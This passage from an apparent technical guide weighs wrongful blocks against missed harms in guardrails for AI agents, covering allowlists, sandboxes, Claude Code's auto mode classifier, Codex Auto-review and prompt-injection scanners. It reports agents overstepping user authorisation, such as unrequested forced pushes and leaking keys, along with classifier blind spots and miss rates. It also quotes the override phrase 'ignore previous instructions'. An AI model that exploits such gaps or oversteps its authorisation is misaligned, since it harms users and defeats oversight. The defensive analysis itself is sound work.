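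How often an allowlist blocks harmless commands depends on how predictable the work is. A nightly job that runs the same six commands needs only six entries. If the agent tries a seventh command, something has probably changed or gone wrong, so refusing it is reasonable. A developer exploring an unfamiliar codebase may need dozens of commands that nobody listed in advance, nearly all of them harmless. Refusing them all would make the agent useless, so an allowlist for this kind of work has to send unlisted commands to a reviewer.

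An allowlist also stops protecting the user if its entries are too broad. A Claude Code rule can allow only `git log`, which displays a project's history, or every git command, including those that discard work. Claude Code offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. If the user approves a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval.

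Hermes's saved approvals can be broader. Nous Research's sample allowlist contains a bare `rm`, the command for deleting files, and Hermes approves saved patterns silently in all later sessions. If a user created this entry by approving the deletion of one old project, Hermes would stop asking about other deletions. The catastrophic tier would still apply, but it doesn't cover deleting a folder of family photos.

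Removing an entry may not take effect immediately either. Hermes reads the list when it starts, so a running session can keep the old approval until the user restarts it.

### Limiting the damage with a sandbox

Both kinds of list depend on predicting what a command will do from its text. A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, whatever its text. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code itself checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every program they start.

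In the threshold formula, a sandbox lowers M, the harm from a miss. Suppose 1% of the commands that match a deletion pattern are harmful, and a wrongful block wastes one minute. If a bad deletion on the host computer wastes 1,000 minutes, allowing a match wastes 10 minutes on average and blocking it wastes about one, so the check should block. If the same deletion happens in a container that takes 20 minutes to rebuild, allowing a match wastes 0.2 minutes on average, so the check should let the command run. This is the reasoning behind Hermes's relaxed checks.

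Sandboxes also stop harmless work. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, point out that a container confines an agent's useful effects as well as its destructive ones. They expect users to quickly turn off blanket restrictions such as a ban on network access.

Adam and colleagues propose putting a small sandbox around each sensitive operation inside a tool. For example, if a tool writes a file wherever the agent asks, a check that only analyses the tool's code in advance has to reject it, because the code could write anywhere. A sandbox around the writing step can check the actual location, allowing a write to the project folder and refusing one to a system file. This should reduce both kinds of error, but tool developers would have to add the sandboxes, and Adam and colleagues have so far tried a prototype on only one real tool server.

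A sandbox protects only what is outside it. Hermes can run shell commands and file operations in a container while its plugins run outside it. Nous Research therefore advises people whose agents read the open web or incoming email to run all of Hermes in a sandbox. If a user passes a password or access token into the container, the agent can still damage any service that credential opens.

### Warning about risky code

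A warning may be enough when an action does no immediate harm. CatLabs' *Hermes Agent Ships Security-Guidance Plugin With 25 Pattern-Matched Vulnerability Rules* describes an optional check on code the agent writes. Its patterns, which Anthropic created for Claude Code, match risky constructions such as weak encryption. By default, Hermes saves the file and adds a warning to the result, so the agent can correct the code in its next step. Users can set Hermes to refuse the file instead.

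The check warns by default because its patterns often match harmless code. For example, weak encryption in a test file looks the same as weak encryption in a finished product. The developers also reduced false alarms by applying each rule only to relevant files, so a rule about Python doesn't run on JavaScript.

CatLabs reports that security-related comments on proposed code changes fell by 30–40% when Anthropic introduced the original version internally. This suggests the warnings led to earlier fixes, but CatLabs mentions no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. The figure also doesn't measure how often agents rewrote code that was already safe.

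Insecure code usually does no harm until someone runs it, which leaves time for the agent, a test or a human reviewer to catch the problem. But some files, such as the settings of some live servers, take effect as soon as the agent saves them, so the rule needs to refuse those writes or hold them for review.

### Reversibility, reach and safe alternatives

Which way a rule leans should depend on whether people can undo the action, whether its effects reach beyond the project, and whether the agent has a safe alternative. The first two affect how much harm a miss does, and the third affects how much harm a wrongful block does. The invented figures below illustrate how much each can move the threshold.

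| Action | Cost of a wrongful block | Cost of a miss | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a project folder that has no backup | 5 minutes | 480 minutes | 1% |
| Delete the same folder after taking a snapshot | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |
| Overwrite a branch that ten people share | 5 minutes | 4,800 minutes | 0.1% |
| Overwrite that branch when an ordinary push would do | 30 seconds | 4,800 minutes | 0.01% |

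Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes an optional Hermes feature that takes such snapshots of the project before file edits and destructive commands, and lets the user restore a single file or the whole project. The higher threshold is justified only if restoring from the snapshot works. If one restore in 20 failed, the average time lost to a miss would rise from 5 minutes to about 29, and the threshold would fall from 50% to about 15%. A designer should therefore test the restore before loosening the rule.

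A local snapshot can't undo effects outside the project. Adam and colleagues describe an agent that copies a settings file from another project and later publishes the new project on GitHub. If the file contains a private access key, the agent has leaked it. They observed that Claude 4.5 Haiku could do this. The copying is easy to undo and the user asked for the publication, so a rule applied to each command separately is unlikely to stop either. The last good time to search the files for keys is just before publication.

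A broad refusal does less harm when the agent has a safe alternative. For example, the agent can use an ordinary push instead of a forced one, or stop its own background job instead of every Python process. The refusal message should name the alternative so that the agent doesn't waste time looking for it. When a user refuses an entire tool, Claude Code can remove it from the model's view, so the agent plans with the remaining tools from the start instead of attempting a call that would fail.

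## What changes when a learned classifier reviews tool calls?

A fixed rule treats every forced push alike, while a learned classifier can allow one that the user asked for and block an identical one that the agent attempted without being asked. Many of the classifier's mistakes are therefore misjudgements of what the user authorised. Designers can still choose the direction of error, largely by how they combine the classifier with other checks.

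### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some tool calls to its classifier. Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent decides to tidy the project's history with a forced push.

1. The user's own restrictions apply first. If the developer has a rule that refuses forced pushes or requires confirmation for them, Claude Code refuses or asks, and the classifier has no say.
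2. Fixed allowances come next. File reads, searches and edits inside the project run without review, and so do commands that match a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`. A forced push is not among them.
3. A fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and gives a one-word verdict without explaining it. Most calls pass at this point.
4. If the filter flags the push, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before answering. Claude Code blocks the push only if this second stage also objects.

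The allowances in step 2 save time, and Anthropic argues that people can review edits to a project through its version history. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage skip the classifier. Users can also suspend the narrow rules, but then every shell command has to wait for the classifier to review it.

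The classifier works from written rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or switching off logging. Most of these rules don't apply if the action falls under an exception or the user specifically asked for it. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a forced push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Anthropic has loosened some of the rules over time. The original defaults blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but the current ones allow them in the repository where the agent is working. This change avoids wrongful blocks but lets through some pushes that the user didn't want.

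The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool outputs either, because they are the usual source of prompt injections. When Anthropic tested other combinations, changing what the classifier read also changed the direction of its errors. Adding the explanations and outputs made it worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

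### What the second stage does to the errors

A stage that reviews only the calls a filter flags can approve some of them, but it can't block calls the filter let through. Adding this stage can therefore only reduce wrongful blocks and increase misses. Anthropic measured both effects on three test sets.

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Wrongful blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
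| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These rates imply that the reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the ordinary calls that the filter had flagged, along with about 11% of the flagged overreach cases and 4% of the flagged data transfers. Whether fewer false alarms justify the additional misses depends on the relative harm of the two errors, worked out earlier for these two settings.

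The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from about 40 blocks, and the true rate is lower if some of those blocks were correct. Both figures describe a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, so today's rates may differ.

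In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. It might treat "clean up the PR" as consent to a forced push, or one earlier approval as consent to a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

The classifier missed fewer attacks when it had more context. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and reported which ones auto mode missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously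 missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic doesn't report how wrongful blocks changed, so part of the gain may come from the classifier blocking more tool calls overall.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on deliberately ambiguous requests. The test used 128 prompts about four chores: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical prompt says that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The test environment also contained similar jobs belonging to other people or tickets, and a fixed policy determined which ones the agent was allowed to touch.

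The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus classified each as within or outside the policy, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 classifications sampled.

| Actions | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 that ran without review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

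The unreviewed actions explain part of the gap between the 81.0% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%. Auto mode's fixed allowances let all 93 of them run, so every harmful one counts as a miss. Leaving them out lowers the miss rate to 70.3% but raises the false-positive rate from 19.8% to 31.9%, because the harmless ones had all counted as correctly allowed.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. Anthropic collected real cases of overreach from its employees' work. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the right answer could depend on a ticket number or an owner's name. A classifier that doesn't receive tool output often can't determine which jobs exist or who owns them. Ji and colleagues say that their rates and Anthropic's are not directly comparable.

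The 81.0% miss rate also depends on how the actions were counted. Deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the miss rate would be 64%. A single session could contribute many actions, so a few sessions that went badly could greatly raise the overall rate.

The classifier blocked more when mistakes could do more harm. When Ji and colleagues moved the same chores from a low-impact setting to a high-impact one, such as live services, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Blocking more is the right response when misses are more harmful, but here it stopped a lot of harmless work for a modest reduction in misses. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks switched off.

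Auto mode's miss rate depends on the task and how precisely the developer describes it. A developer who gives precise instructions about their own project should expect a rate closer to Anthropic's 17%, while one who gives vague instructions about shared servers should expect a rate closer to the stress test's 81%.

### When the text doesn't reveal the effect

Some commands do different things in different projects. `make clean` runs whatever the project's build file lists under `clean`. It usually deletes temporary files, but a badly written build file could make it delete source code. A reviewer that reads only the command and the conversation can't tell which will happen.

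Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool damages a file, and paired each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. They ran auto mode with other companies' models, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval.

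Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, first runs each command in an isolated container that it can restore from a snapshot. It then gives the reviewer a short report of the files changed and the network connections attempted. Wu and colleagues put Caper into Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier and kept the agent and reviewer models the same. Because the reviewer had more information, harm in the dangerous tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9% and wrongful blocks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

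The reviewer also blocked far more harmless twins when it was suspicious but lacked evidence. In a simpler test program outside Claude Code, the same reviewer model blocked 61.8% of them without the report and 1.0% with it.

Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command, so the tasks favour Caper. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark with more varied dangers. There, the agent caused harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and in 10.0% when Caper replaced it. Without any approval step, the agent caused harm in 19.7%, but it ran in the simpler program, so the classifier may not account for the whole drop to 14.8%. Caper also can't try out an action whose effects leave the computer, such as sending an email, because restoring the container wouldn't undo it.

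### OpenAI's Auto-review and its approval rate

Codex relies on a sandbox, whereas Claude Code uses a list of allowed actions. With Auto-review, a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. This agent receives tool outputs and can look up missing facts, so it has more evidence than auto mode's classifier, but it also reads text that strangers may have written.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer received 720 and denied seven. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on a sample of requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so they used artificial cases to measure misses. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the artificial cases of overreach, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

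It is tempting to subtract 99.1% from 100% and call the result a false-positive rate of 0.9%. But an approval rate covers all the requests in the sample, while a false-positive rate covers only the harmless ones. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share denied = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f.

If the share denied is 0.9% and 1 − m is 90.3%, f depends on how many of the requests were harmful. If none were harmful, f is 0.9%. If 0.5% were harmful, correct denials make up half of all denials and f is about 0.45%. If 1% were harmful, correct denials make up all of them and f is about zero. The approval rate is the same in all three cases. A reviewer that approved every request would have a 100% approval rate but would catch no harmful requests.

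Trębacz and colleagues used only requests that users had approved, which should have removed some of the harmful ones. Some probably remained, because Anthropic's tester study found that people approve many dangerous commands. The requests that users refused, which the sample excludes, may also be harder to judge.

Trębacz and colleagues also report a 99.93% approval rate for all actions, including those inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never received. OpenAI could raise this figure by widening the sandbox, without improving the reviewer.

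The share of sessions with a denial is just as ambiguous. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included an auto mode denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. The denials at Gusto could therefore all be mistakes, although one engineer there said the blocks he encountered made sense.

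In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the models. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode's classifier had almost no attacks left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded. Auto-review and the sandbox together therefore cut successful attacks by about two thirds, a larger drop in percentage points than this test could have shown for auto mode.

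### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic's August 2026 comparison comes closer to measuring harm in real use. Among flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 381 sessions in total in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the systems also flagged dangerous commands that the classifier then blocked. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions in each mode or the share that the systems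 flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule out this explanation.

Some users also choose manual review for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but switches to checking each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions, even when the person reviews carefully.

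Another bias may work against auto mode. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so each session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm. The gap might therefore be wider if measured per action. The sample also covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may not be typical.

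### Running two checks side by side

Auto mode blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design for agent security in which one flag is enough. An action that the fixed policy doesn't settle can go to 37 pattern rules and a small learned classifier, which run at the same time, and the system blocks the action if either flags it.

Two hypothetical checks each have a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes the same mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, we can multiply their error rates to find how often both make the same mistake.

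When both must object:

wrongful blocks = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

misses = 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 36%

When either can block:

wrongful blocks = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

misses = 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

Real checks often fail on the same cases. If they make identical mistakes, both arrangements give 5% and 20%, the same as one check alone. When their mistakes only partly overlap, designers need to know how often the second check fails on the cases where the first one fails. If the second check misses half of the harmful actions that the first one misses, letting either check block an action gives a miss rate of 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%, rather than the 4% expected if the checks failed independently.

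Auto mode's two stages use the same model and the same material, so their errors are probably closely related. If the reasoning stage would never flag a call that the filter passes, running the reasoning stage alone would give the same 0.4% and 17%. The filter would then affect only speed and cost, because more than nine in ten ordinary calls would skip the slower review.

Fokou argues that different kinds of check are unlikely to fail on the same attack. That is a good reason to pair rules with a classifier, although the paper doesn't measure how often the two fail together. The combination also wrongly blocks every call that either one would wrongly block alone, as happened when Yang took the stricter of a rule set's verdict and a model's.

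### Parallax's exemptions

Parallax blocked all 280 attacks in Fokou's test when its classifier was active for every type of action, but it also blocked 18 of 50 harmless actions (36%). The classifier caused 14 of these wrongful blocks, a language model that reviews some of the remaining actions caused four, and the rules caused none. Fokou had trained the classifier to recognise prompt injections in text, and it misclassified ordinary file contents, emails and web requests as attacks. Its confidence in these verdicts was 1.00, so raising the threshold would not have prevented them.

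The default settings therefore exempt seven types of action from the classifier: writing, deleting, moving and copying files, sending emails and messages, and making web requests. Because several of these can do serious harm, the pattern rules still apply, and the language model reviews each action in place of the classifier. With the exemptions, Parallax blocked none of the 50 harmless actions and 277 of the 280 attacks (98.9%). The three misses were ambiguous actions that the language model judged acceptable.

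If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the exemptions are worthwhile under the loss formula used earlier unless a miss is more than about 34,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. The exact number is unreliable because the test was small. Zero wrongful blocks out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and Fokou notes that the language model's four wrongful blocks might not recur in another run. Fokou also added rules after earlier tests exposed gaps, so the system might miss a larger share of new attacks. Even so, a fall in wrongful blocks from 36% to below about 7% is large, and few users would put up with an agent that had a third of its harmless actions blocked.

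Exempting whole types of action is a crude fix for a classifier trained on the wrong data. Fokou expects that retraining the classifier on labelled agent actions would make most of the exemptions unnecessary.

### Recovering from a block

A wrongful block does less harm if the agent can finish the task another way. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Codex gives its agent similar instructions, and tells it to stop and ask the user if no materially safer route exists.

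Let c be the cost of a retry, r the share of wrongful blocks after which the agent finishes anyway, and S the loss when it doesn't. The average cost of a wrongful block is then

B = c + (1 − r)S.

Suppose a retry costs 10 cents and a failed overnight job costs $50. If the agent never recovers from a wrong block, the expected cost of that block, B, is $50.10. If it recovers nine times out of ten, B is $5.10. If a miss costs $5,000 (M), the threshold for blocking, B/(B + M), falls from about 1% to 0.1%. When the agent recovers more often, the check can therefore be stricter and block calls that are less likely to be dangerous, without ruining much work.

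Trębacz and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 17.6% without any approval. In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a tool that also overwrote a source file. Caper blocked the tool and gave the reason, and the agent then copied the files itself.

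Both results mostly concern blocks that were probably correct, where a safer route likely exists. After a wrongful block, the agent may have no alternative, because the blocked action is what the user wanted. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the user had authorised restarts of live services, but auto mode blocked them. The agent then retried the restarts one by one, which led to further wrongful blocks.

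When the classifier lacks information about a company's systems, the user has to supply it. By default, auto mode trusts only the folder and repository where the agent is working, so it may block a harmless upload to the company's own storage. An administrator can describe the company's repositories, storage and internal services in ordinary sentences, which the classifier then reads along with its rules. Anthropic says that listing the company's code-hosting account and main internal services resolves the most common mistaken blocks.

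Letting the agent continue after a correct block also adds risk, because the classifier may wrongly allow one of the new attempts. Both products reduce this risk by limiting repeated denials.

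## Which way should checks on prompts and incoming text lean?

A check on text should usually warn rather than block when the agent has fetched the text for the user's task. Blocking makes more sense when a stranger's text would become part of the agent's instructions, or when the operator can describe in advance what people may ask for. Text does no damage until the agent acts on it, so a later check may still prevent the harm. A miss is therefore less serious here than on a tool call, while withholding a document can still ruin the task.

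### The same phrase from different authors

A regular expression matches the words "ignore previous instructions" whether they appear in a user's message, on a hotel's web page or in a security manual. A user who types them has probably changed their mind, and the agent should comply. On the hotel's page they are almost certainly an attack, because the hotel has no reason to give orders to a visitor's agent. In the manual they are an example that the reader needs.

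This happens to real scanners. An audit on skills.sh, a directory of add-ons for agents, noted injection phrases in documentation about Hermes but judged them educational, because they are examples of what Hermes's own scanner looks for. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a small company's scanner for the files that programming agents read as instructions. It wrongly flagged 3 of the company's 116 files, and all three were its own security scripts. The scanner also caught all 10 attack files in a test, but the same people wrote the attacks and the scanner, and 10 out of 10 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 31%.

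Who wrote the text also matters for typed messages. An agent is supposed to obey the programmer who runs it on their own computer, so a check for injection in that programmer's messages has little to find. A customer writing to a company's support agent is a stranger to the company and may be an attacker.

Project instruction files are harder to classify. Developers use files such as AGENTS.md to give agents instructions to follow when working on a project, so finding instructions there isn't a sign of an attack, although anyone who can change the project can change the file.

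### What a mistaken flag costs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise a 40-page security manual and email the summary to a colleague. One page quotes an attack phrase, and a scanner flags it. The harm from this false alarm depends on how the system responds to the flag.

| Response | What happens to the task |
|---|---|
| Block the manual | The agent has nothing to summarise |
| Remove the flagged page | The summary leaves out one page, and the developer may not notice |
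| Add a warning | The agent reads the whole manual and probably writes a normal summary |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | The agent writes a normal summary but needs approval to send the email |

Removing text is less disruptive than blocking, but a mistaken removal is harder to see. A program that removes a passage should leave a note in its place so the agent can tell the user what is missing.

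Claude Code's auto mode warns the agent about suspect text and reminds it to keep to what the user asked for. Anthropic made a similar choice for agents that hand part of a task to a helper agent. The classifier can refuse the handover, but if the helper's actions look suspicious when it finishes, the main agent still receives the results with a warning. Discarding them would waste all the helper's work.

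The drawback is that a warning works only if the agent heeds it, and the agent is what the attack is trying to mislead. Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's action classifier but not for the scanner behind these warnings, and its article doesn't report how often agents heed them.

A guardrail can narrow permissions without relying on the agent's judgement, and sometimes without a scanner. In a local session, Hermes runs a script the agent has written without first asking about the whole script, provided that the user typed the message and is there to answer any prompts. If a plugin or a notice from a background process started the agent's turn, Hermes asks first. This check depends only on where the message came from, so it can't go wrong by misreading the wording. The drawback is an extra prompt for every harmless script in such a turn.

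Other designs restrict the agent from the start. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) mentions CaMeL, which stops untrusted content from changing the agent's sequence of steps, and Progent, which limits what the agent's tools may do. Restrictions like CaMeL's suit a request to summarise a page better than a request to follow the installation steps on it, because a user who asks for the installation wants the page to determine what the agent does.

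### Project files in Hermes

If anything in a project instruction file matches the injection scan, Hermes withholds the whole file and puts a notice in its place. Nous Research's *Context Files* lists what the scan looks for, including phrases that override earlier instructions, hidden text and attempts to read passwords. Hermes also scans instruction files it finds in subfolders while the agent works.

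Blocking is easier to justify for a project file than for a web page. Hermes adds the main project file to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives throughout a session, with an instruction to follow it. A warning about the file would contradict that instruction. Withholding the whole file also makes sense if someone has tampered with it, because an attacker who planted one line may have planted others that the scan doesn't recognise.

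But a wrongful block can make the agent dangerous. Nous Research's sample project file includes an instruction never to directly edit the files that change the database's structure, and a warning that another file contains real access keys and must stay out of the shared codebase. If the scan blocked this project file because of an unrelated line, the agent would lose both and might publish the keys. The notice should therefore prompt the user to review the file before the agent continues.

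The identity file that users write for their own agent loads with a warning if a scan finds a match. Nous Research trusts this file because the agent's file-editing tools need approval to change it and a downloaded project can't supply it. The exception doesn't cover an identity file that comes with a profile somebody else made. Hermes installs such profiles without scanning that file or asking for approval, so it blocks the file if a later scan finds a match.

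The scan can also miss attacks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9366* (2026) records a flaw in the April 2026 version that could let injected instructions through. Nous Research describes the patterns as heuristics and advises users to read the instruction files of any project they didn't write.

jedi.be's *intercepting prompt injection at the syscall level* describes a prototype that scans the same kind of file for Claude Code but puts a warning in front of the text instead of withholding it. That keeps the project's conventions available after a false alarm. It is a reasonable choice for a team's own repository, where most matches are probably harmless, but a risky one for a project that a developer has just downloaded from a stranger.

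A record of changes can help to separate these cases, because an unexplained edit is evidence of tampering that a file's wording alone can't provide. Workloft stores a fingerprint of each instruction file it trusts and inspects only files that are new or have changed. Staff therefore deal with a false alarm once per version of a file, not every day. NVIDIA likewise recommends protecting the integrity of these files and monitoring them for unexpected changes.

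### Listing what users may ask for

A company that runs a support agent can describe the agent's job and use a check to block everything outside it. Pal and colleagues built such a check at Uber. A language model receives each message with a list of permitted requests and answers "allow" or "block". The same model checks the agent's reply before the user receives it.

Pal and colleagues tested five versions on 2,000 messages to and from four kinds of agent, which handled office work, Slack, banking and travel. Of these, 1,004 were legitimate, 500 were attacks and 496 were outside the agent's job, such as a banking request sent to the travel agent. Most were synthetic, written by a language model or built from templates.

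| What the model received | Legitimate messages blocked | Attacks missed | Out-of-scope messages missed | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 3.7% | 7.4% | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| A list of permitted requests and replies | 3.7% | 3.2% | 16.7% | 9.9% |
| The same list after refinement | 3.6% | 3.0% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| A list of forbidden ones | 8.7% | 12.8% | 85.5% | 49.0% |
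| Both lists | 8.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

The list of forbidden requests was bound to miss most out-of-scope messages, because nobody can name every subject that a bank's agent shouldn't discuss. More surprisingly, it missed four times as many attacks as the first list of permitted requests, and it blocked more than twice as many legitimate messages. It even did worse than the general description on both counts. This is good evidence for describing what is permitted when an agent has a narrow job. A programming agent's users may ask for almost anything, so its list of permitted requests would have to be very broad.

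Adding a list of forbidden requests to the refined list cut misses from 47 to 20 but raised wrongful blocks from 36 to 82. Pal and colleagues conclude that the forbidden list isn't a useful complement, because adding it lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 94.9%. But accuracy counts both errors equally, and half the messages in this test deserved blocking. If 1 message in 100 deserves blocking, adding the forbidden list is worthwhile when a miss is more than about 167 times as bad as a wrongful block. That could be true of an agent that can transfer money, but is unlikely for one that only answers questions about flights.

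The refinement also improved the check on messages nobody had used to write it. Over three versions, misses fell from 11.5% to 5.1% to 2.7%. Wrongful blocks fell from 4.8% to 2.7%, then rose to 3.9%, so the last revision made the check lean further towards blocking.

A larger problem is that Pal and colleagues based the correct answers on the same list of permitted requests that they gave the model. The test therefore measures how well the model applies the list, not whether the list is right. If a customer makes a reasonable request that the list omits, blocking it counts as correct. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that such lists tend to be too strict in practice, because nobody can foresee every legitimate request.

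Uber deals with this by first running the check in shadow mode, where it classifies real messages but doesn't block any. Staff can then add legitimate requests that the list left out. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, fewer than 1% of legitimate messages are blocked and fewer than 2% of improper ones get through, but they don't say how many reviewed messages these figures come from. The service also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that are too long for the model. If most of those are legitimate and the users get no answer, the length limit causes more wrongful blocks than the model does.

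In a separate comparison, Uber also chose the model that wrongly blocked fewer messages. It approved 99–100% of legitimate messages and 15% of attacks. A slower model approved 96–99% of legitimate messages and 7% of attacks, but it took 150 milliseconds instead of 95, which was over Uber's limit.

These results apply to what users type. Pal and colleagues didn't test injections in fetched content, and a list of permitted requests would be hard to adapt to it because nobody can list everything a useful web page might contain. The check blocked 92.2% of their 180 mixed messages, most of which joined a legitimate request to an improper one. A customer can resend the legitimate part, but similar blocking could be harder to work around on a web page, where an injected line usually sits among content the user needs and the agent can't ask the page's author for a clean copy.

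### Airbnb's layers

PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) reports that Airbnb's AI resolves nearly 45% of customer inquiries, so a wrongful block may affect someone locked out of a rental. QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng, outlines the guardrails but gives no error rates.

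First, a fixed cleaning step strips out disguises, such as unusual encodings, before any model reads the message. Cleaning is gentler than blocking because an honest customer's message still arrives, but it can damage harmless text. For example, Persian and several Indian languages use invisible joining characters in normal spelling, so removing all of them would alter some customers' words. The abstract doesn't list the characters Airbnb removes.

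Trained classifiers then check both the customer's message and the agent's draft reply for injections, attempts to override the agent's safety rules, and harmful content. Airbnb also deletes blocked messages from the conversation history, because the agent would otherwise reread them on its next turn and they could influence later replies. A customer whose message is wrongly blocked has to repeat any details it contained, such as a booking number.

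The guardrails also take account of repeated attempts instead of judging each message in isolation, which can help with both missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, its errors are independent, and the company suspends an account after three flags. Without the suspension rule, an attacker who makes ten attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. With it, the attacker has a 49% chance, because at least one of the first three attempts must get through. An honest customer who sends ten messages has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of being suspended.

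In practice, a classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer reporting a phishing message may quote it several times, and the classifier may flag it every time. Three flags on the same quotation are hardly more informative than one, so a sensible rule would count different attempts and have a person review the account before suspending it.

Before enforcing its guardrails, Airbnb ran them in shadow mode and found that one configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages. Blocked customers may leave without complaining, so a company that skips this step could easily overlook the problem.

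Airbnb responds to new attacks in stages. Engineers can add a regular expression, change the instructions of a model that needs no retraining, or train a classifier. A regular expression written in a hurry is likely to block some harmless messages. That is tolerable for a few days during an attack, but it makes the expression a poor permanent rule.

### When to withhold text and when to warn

The harm from a wrongful block depends on whether the agent can do without the text. If a scanner withholds one of ten search results, the agent can use the other nine, but the task fails if the scanner withholds the contract that the user wants to discuss.

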